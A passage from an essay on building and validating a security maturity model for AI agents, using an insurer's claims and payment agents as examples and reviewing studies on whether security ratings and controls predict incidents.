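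The drawback is that one assessor's mistake can decide the result. If assessors judge each of eight requirements correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, an agent that meets all eight will pass only about 66% of the time (0.95^8). A model should therefore have few, clear minimum requirements and require a second assessor to check any failure that determines the level. It should also require publication of all eight results, so that readers can see why an agent failed.

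Borah would apply all six requirements to every agent in production. That seems too strict for an agent that only suggests titles for meeting notes. Targets should rise with an agent's autonomy, because fewer people can catch its mistakes, and with the damage it could do. Targets for three of the insurer's agents might look like this:

| Measure | Sorts complaints | Prepares payments for a clerk | Pays claims on its own |
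|---|---|---|---|
| Time from compromise to last action | One working day | One hour | Five minutes |
| Planted wrong payments caught by the clerk | Not applicable | At least 95% | Not applicable |
| Most it can pay out in a day | Nothing | $100,000, all released by the clerk | $20,000 |
| Sampled actions traced to their cause | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Attack tests | Yearly | Quarterly | Quarterly and after every significant change |

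The insurer could meet easier targets by putting a clerk back in charge of payments. It might appoint one who approves everything, but the planted payments should reveal that.

A company-wide figure could then be the share of agents that meet the targets for their type. If 90 of the insurer's 100 known agents do, the figure is 90%. But the insurer has an estimated 120 agents, and counting the 20 unknown ones as failures lowers the figure to 75%. Under this method, finding an unsafe agent doesn't lower the score, so the insurer has no incentive to avoid looking. The insurer should still list its most dangerous agents separately, since the claims agent could be among the failures.

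### Testing the model

Before anyone relies on the levels, two teams should assess the same companies separately and compare results. Each team needs to gather its own evidence, because AgentStripes gave fairly consistent levels when judges saw the same files but not when the files changed.

The teams should also be independent of each other. When Telukunta and colleagues classified agent failures with two differently worded prompts to the same language model, Cohen's kappa was 0.83. It fell to 0.64 when they compared the results with those of another company's model. Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa because it includes agreement by chance. If 90% of companies are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, two assessors who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time.

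The harder test is whether companies at higher levels have fewer or smaller incidents. Researchers would have to score the companies before counting incidents, and adjust for how much each company uses agents. A company with four incidents among 100 agents has a lower rate than one with a single incident among ten. Researchers would also have to measure losses, because good payment limits may leave the number of wrong payments unchanged but make each one much smaller.

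Expert opinion is a quicker but weaker test. Naik and colleagues describe CLEAR, a set of agent measurements. Its combined score had a correlation of 0.83 with the judgement of 15 people who manage deployments, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This suggests that CLEAR captures what those managers look for, but they could all have overlooked the same weakness.

### What earlier security scores predicted

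Security ratings for ordinary companies have some link to incidents. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a study of Bitsight's ratings, which it calculates from what it can observe of a company's systems over the internet. Marsh compared data on 365,000 organisations with incidents reported between 2018 and 2021, and found statistically significant correlations for the overall rating and 13 narrower measures. Of the narrower measures, the speed of installing updates had the strongest correlation. Bitsight sells these ratings, but Marsh did the analysis without giving Bitsight access to the incident data.

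In a sample this large, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant, and Bitsight's summary doesn't give the size of the correlations. An external scan also can't show how many customer files the claims agent can read.

A company's size may account for much of the apparent effect of its security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a study of web hosting providers in which the number of addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

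The order of events can mislead researchers too. Some firms buy more protection because attackers often target them, and others buy it after an attack, so security controls can appear to increase risk. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021, limited to the 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government directive on cybersecurity. In the initial analysis, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-point rise in the probability of an incident.

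To correct for this, Gandal and colleagues used whether each firm had fully implemented the directive, because firms that had were more likely to have adopted their controls before the year in question. With this correction, six basic controls, including using strong passwords and installing updates promptly, reduced the probability of an incident among the riskiest firms from 80% to 42%.

This is the best evidence here that security controls prevent incidents, but it is far from conclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 81 percentage points to an increase of five (p = 0.09). Firms that followed the directive may also have been more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, in which case some of the reduction would be due to that care rather than to the six controls. The firms reported their own controls, and "incident" included attempted attacks that their staff had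 to handle. Only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly how timing can mislead. The researchers matched 102 US organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries, and counted how many of five basic security functions each covered with at least one product.

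| | 2018, before the attacks | 2022, after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.54 | 2.42 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 |

The range of security products a company owned did not consistently predict whether it would be attacked with ransomware. Broader security was associated with more attacks in the 2022 figures, but the 2018 figures show almost no difference. This is another reason for a maturity model not to award points for buying tools. The data also don't show how well companies had set up the products they owned.

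The most impressive figures concern Cyber Essentials, a UK government certificate for basic security. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than others with the same policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* gives a later figure of 92%. But DSIT acknowledges that organisations that seek a certificate may be more inclined towards good security than the rest. The certificate is also pass or fail, so these figures can't show whether a company at level 4 of a maturity model is safer than one at level 3.

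Better monitoring can distort all such comparisons. S&P Global found that companies with higher cybersecurity scores were more likely to track and report incidents. Insurance claims partly avoid this problem because a company has a financial reason to report a large loss, even if its logs are poor.

None of these studies tested a maturity model with levels or measured controls for agents, but Marsh's method could work for both. The insurer in these examples also sells cyber insurance, so it could ask its business customers about the eight measures before their policies begin and compare their answers with their claims a year later. It would need to check a sample of the answers, since customers who want a lower premium have a reason to exaggerate. It would probably also need to pool its data with other insurers', because few customers will have made a claim involving an agent.
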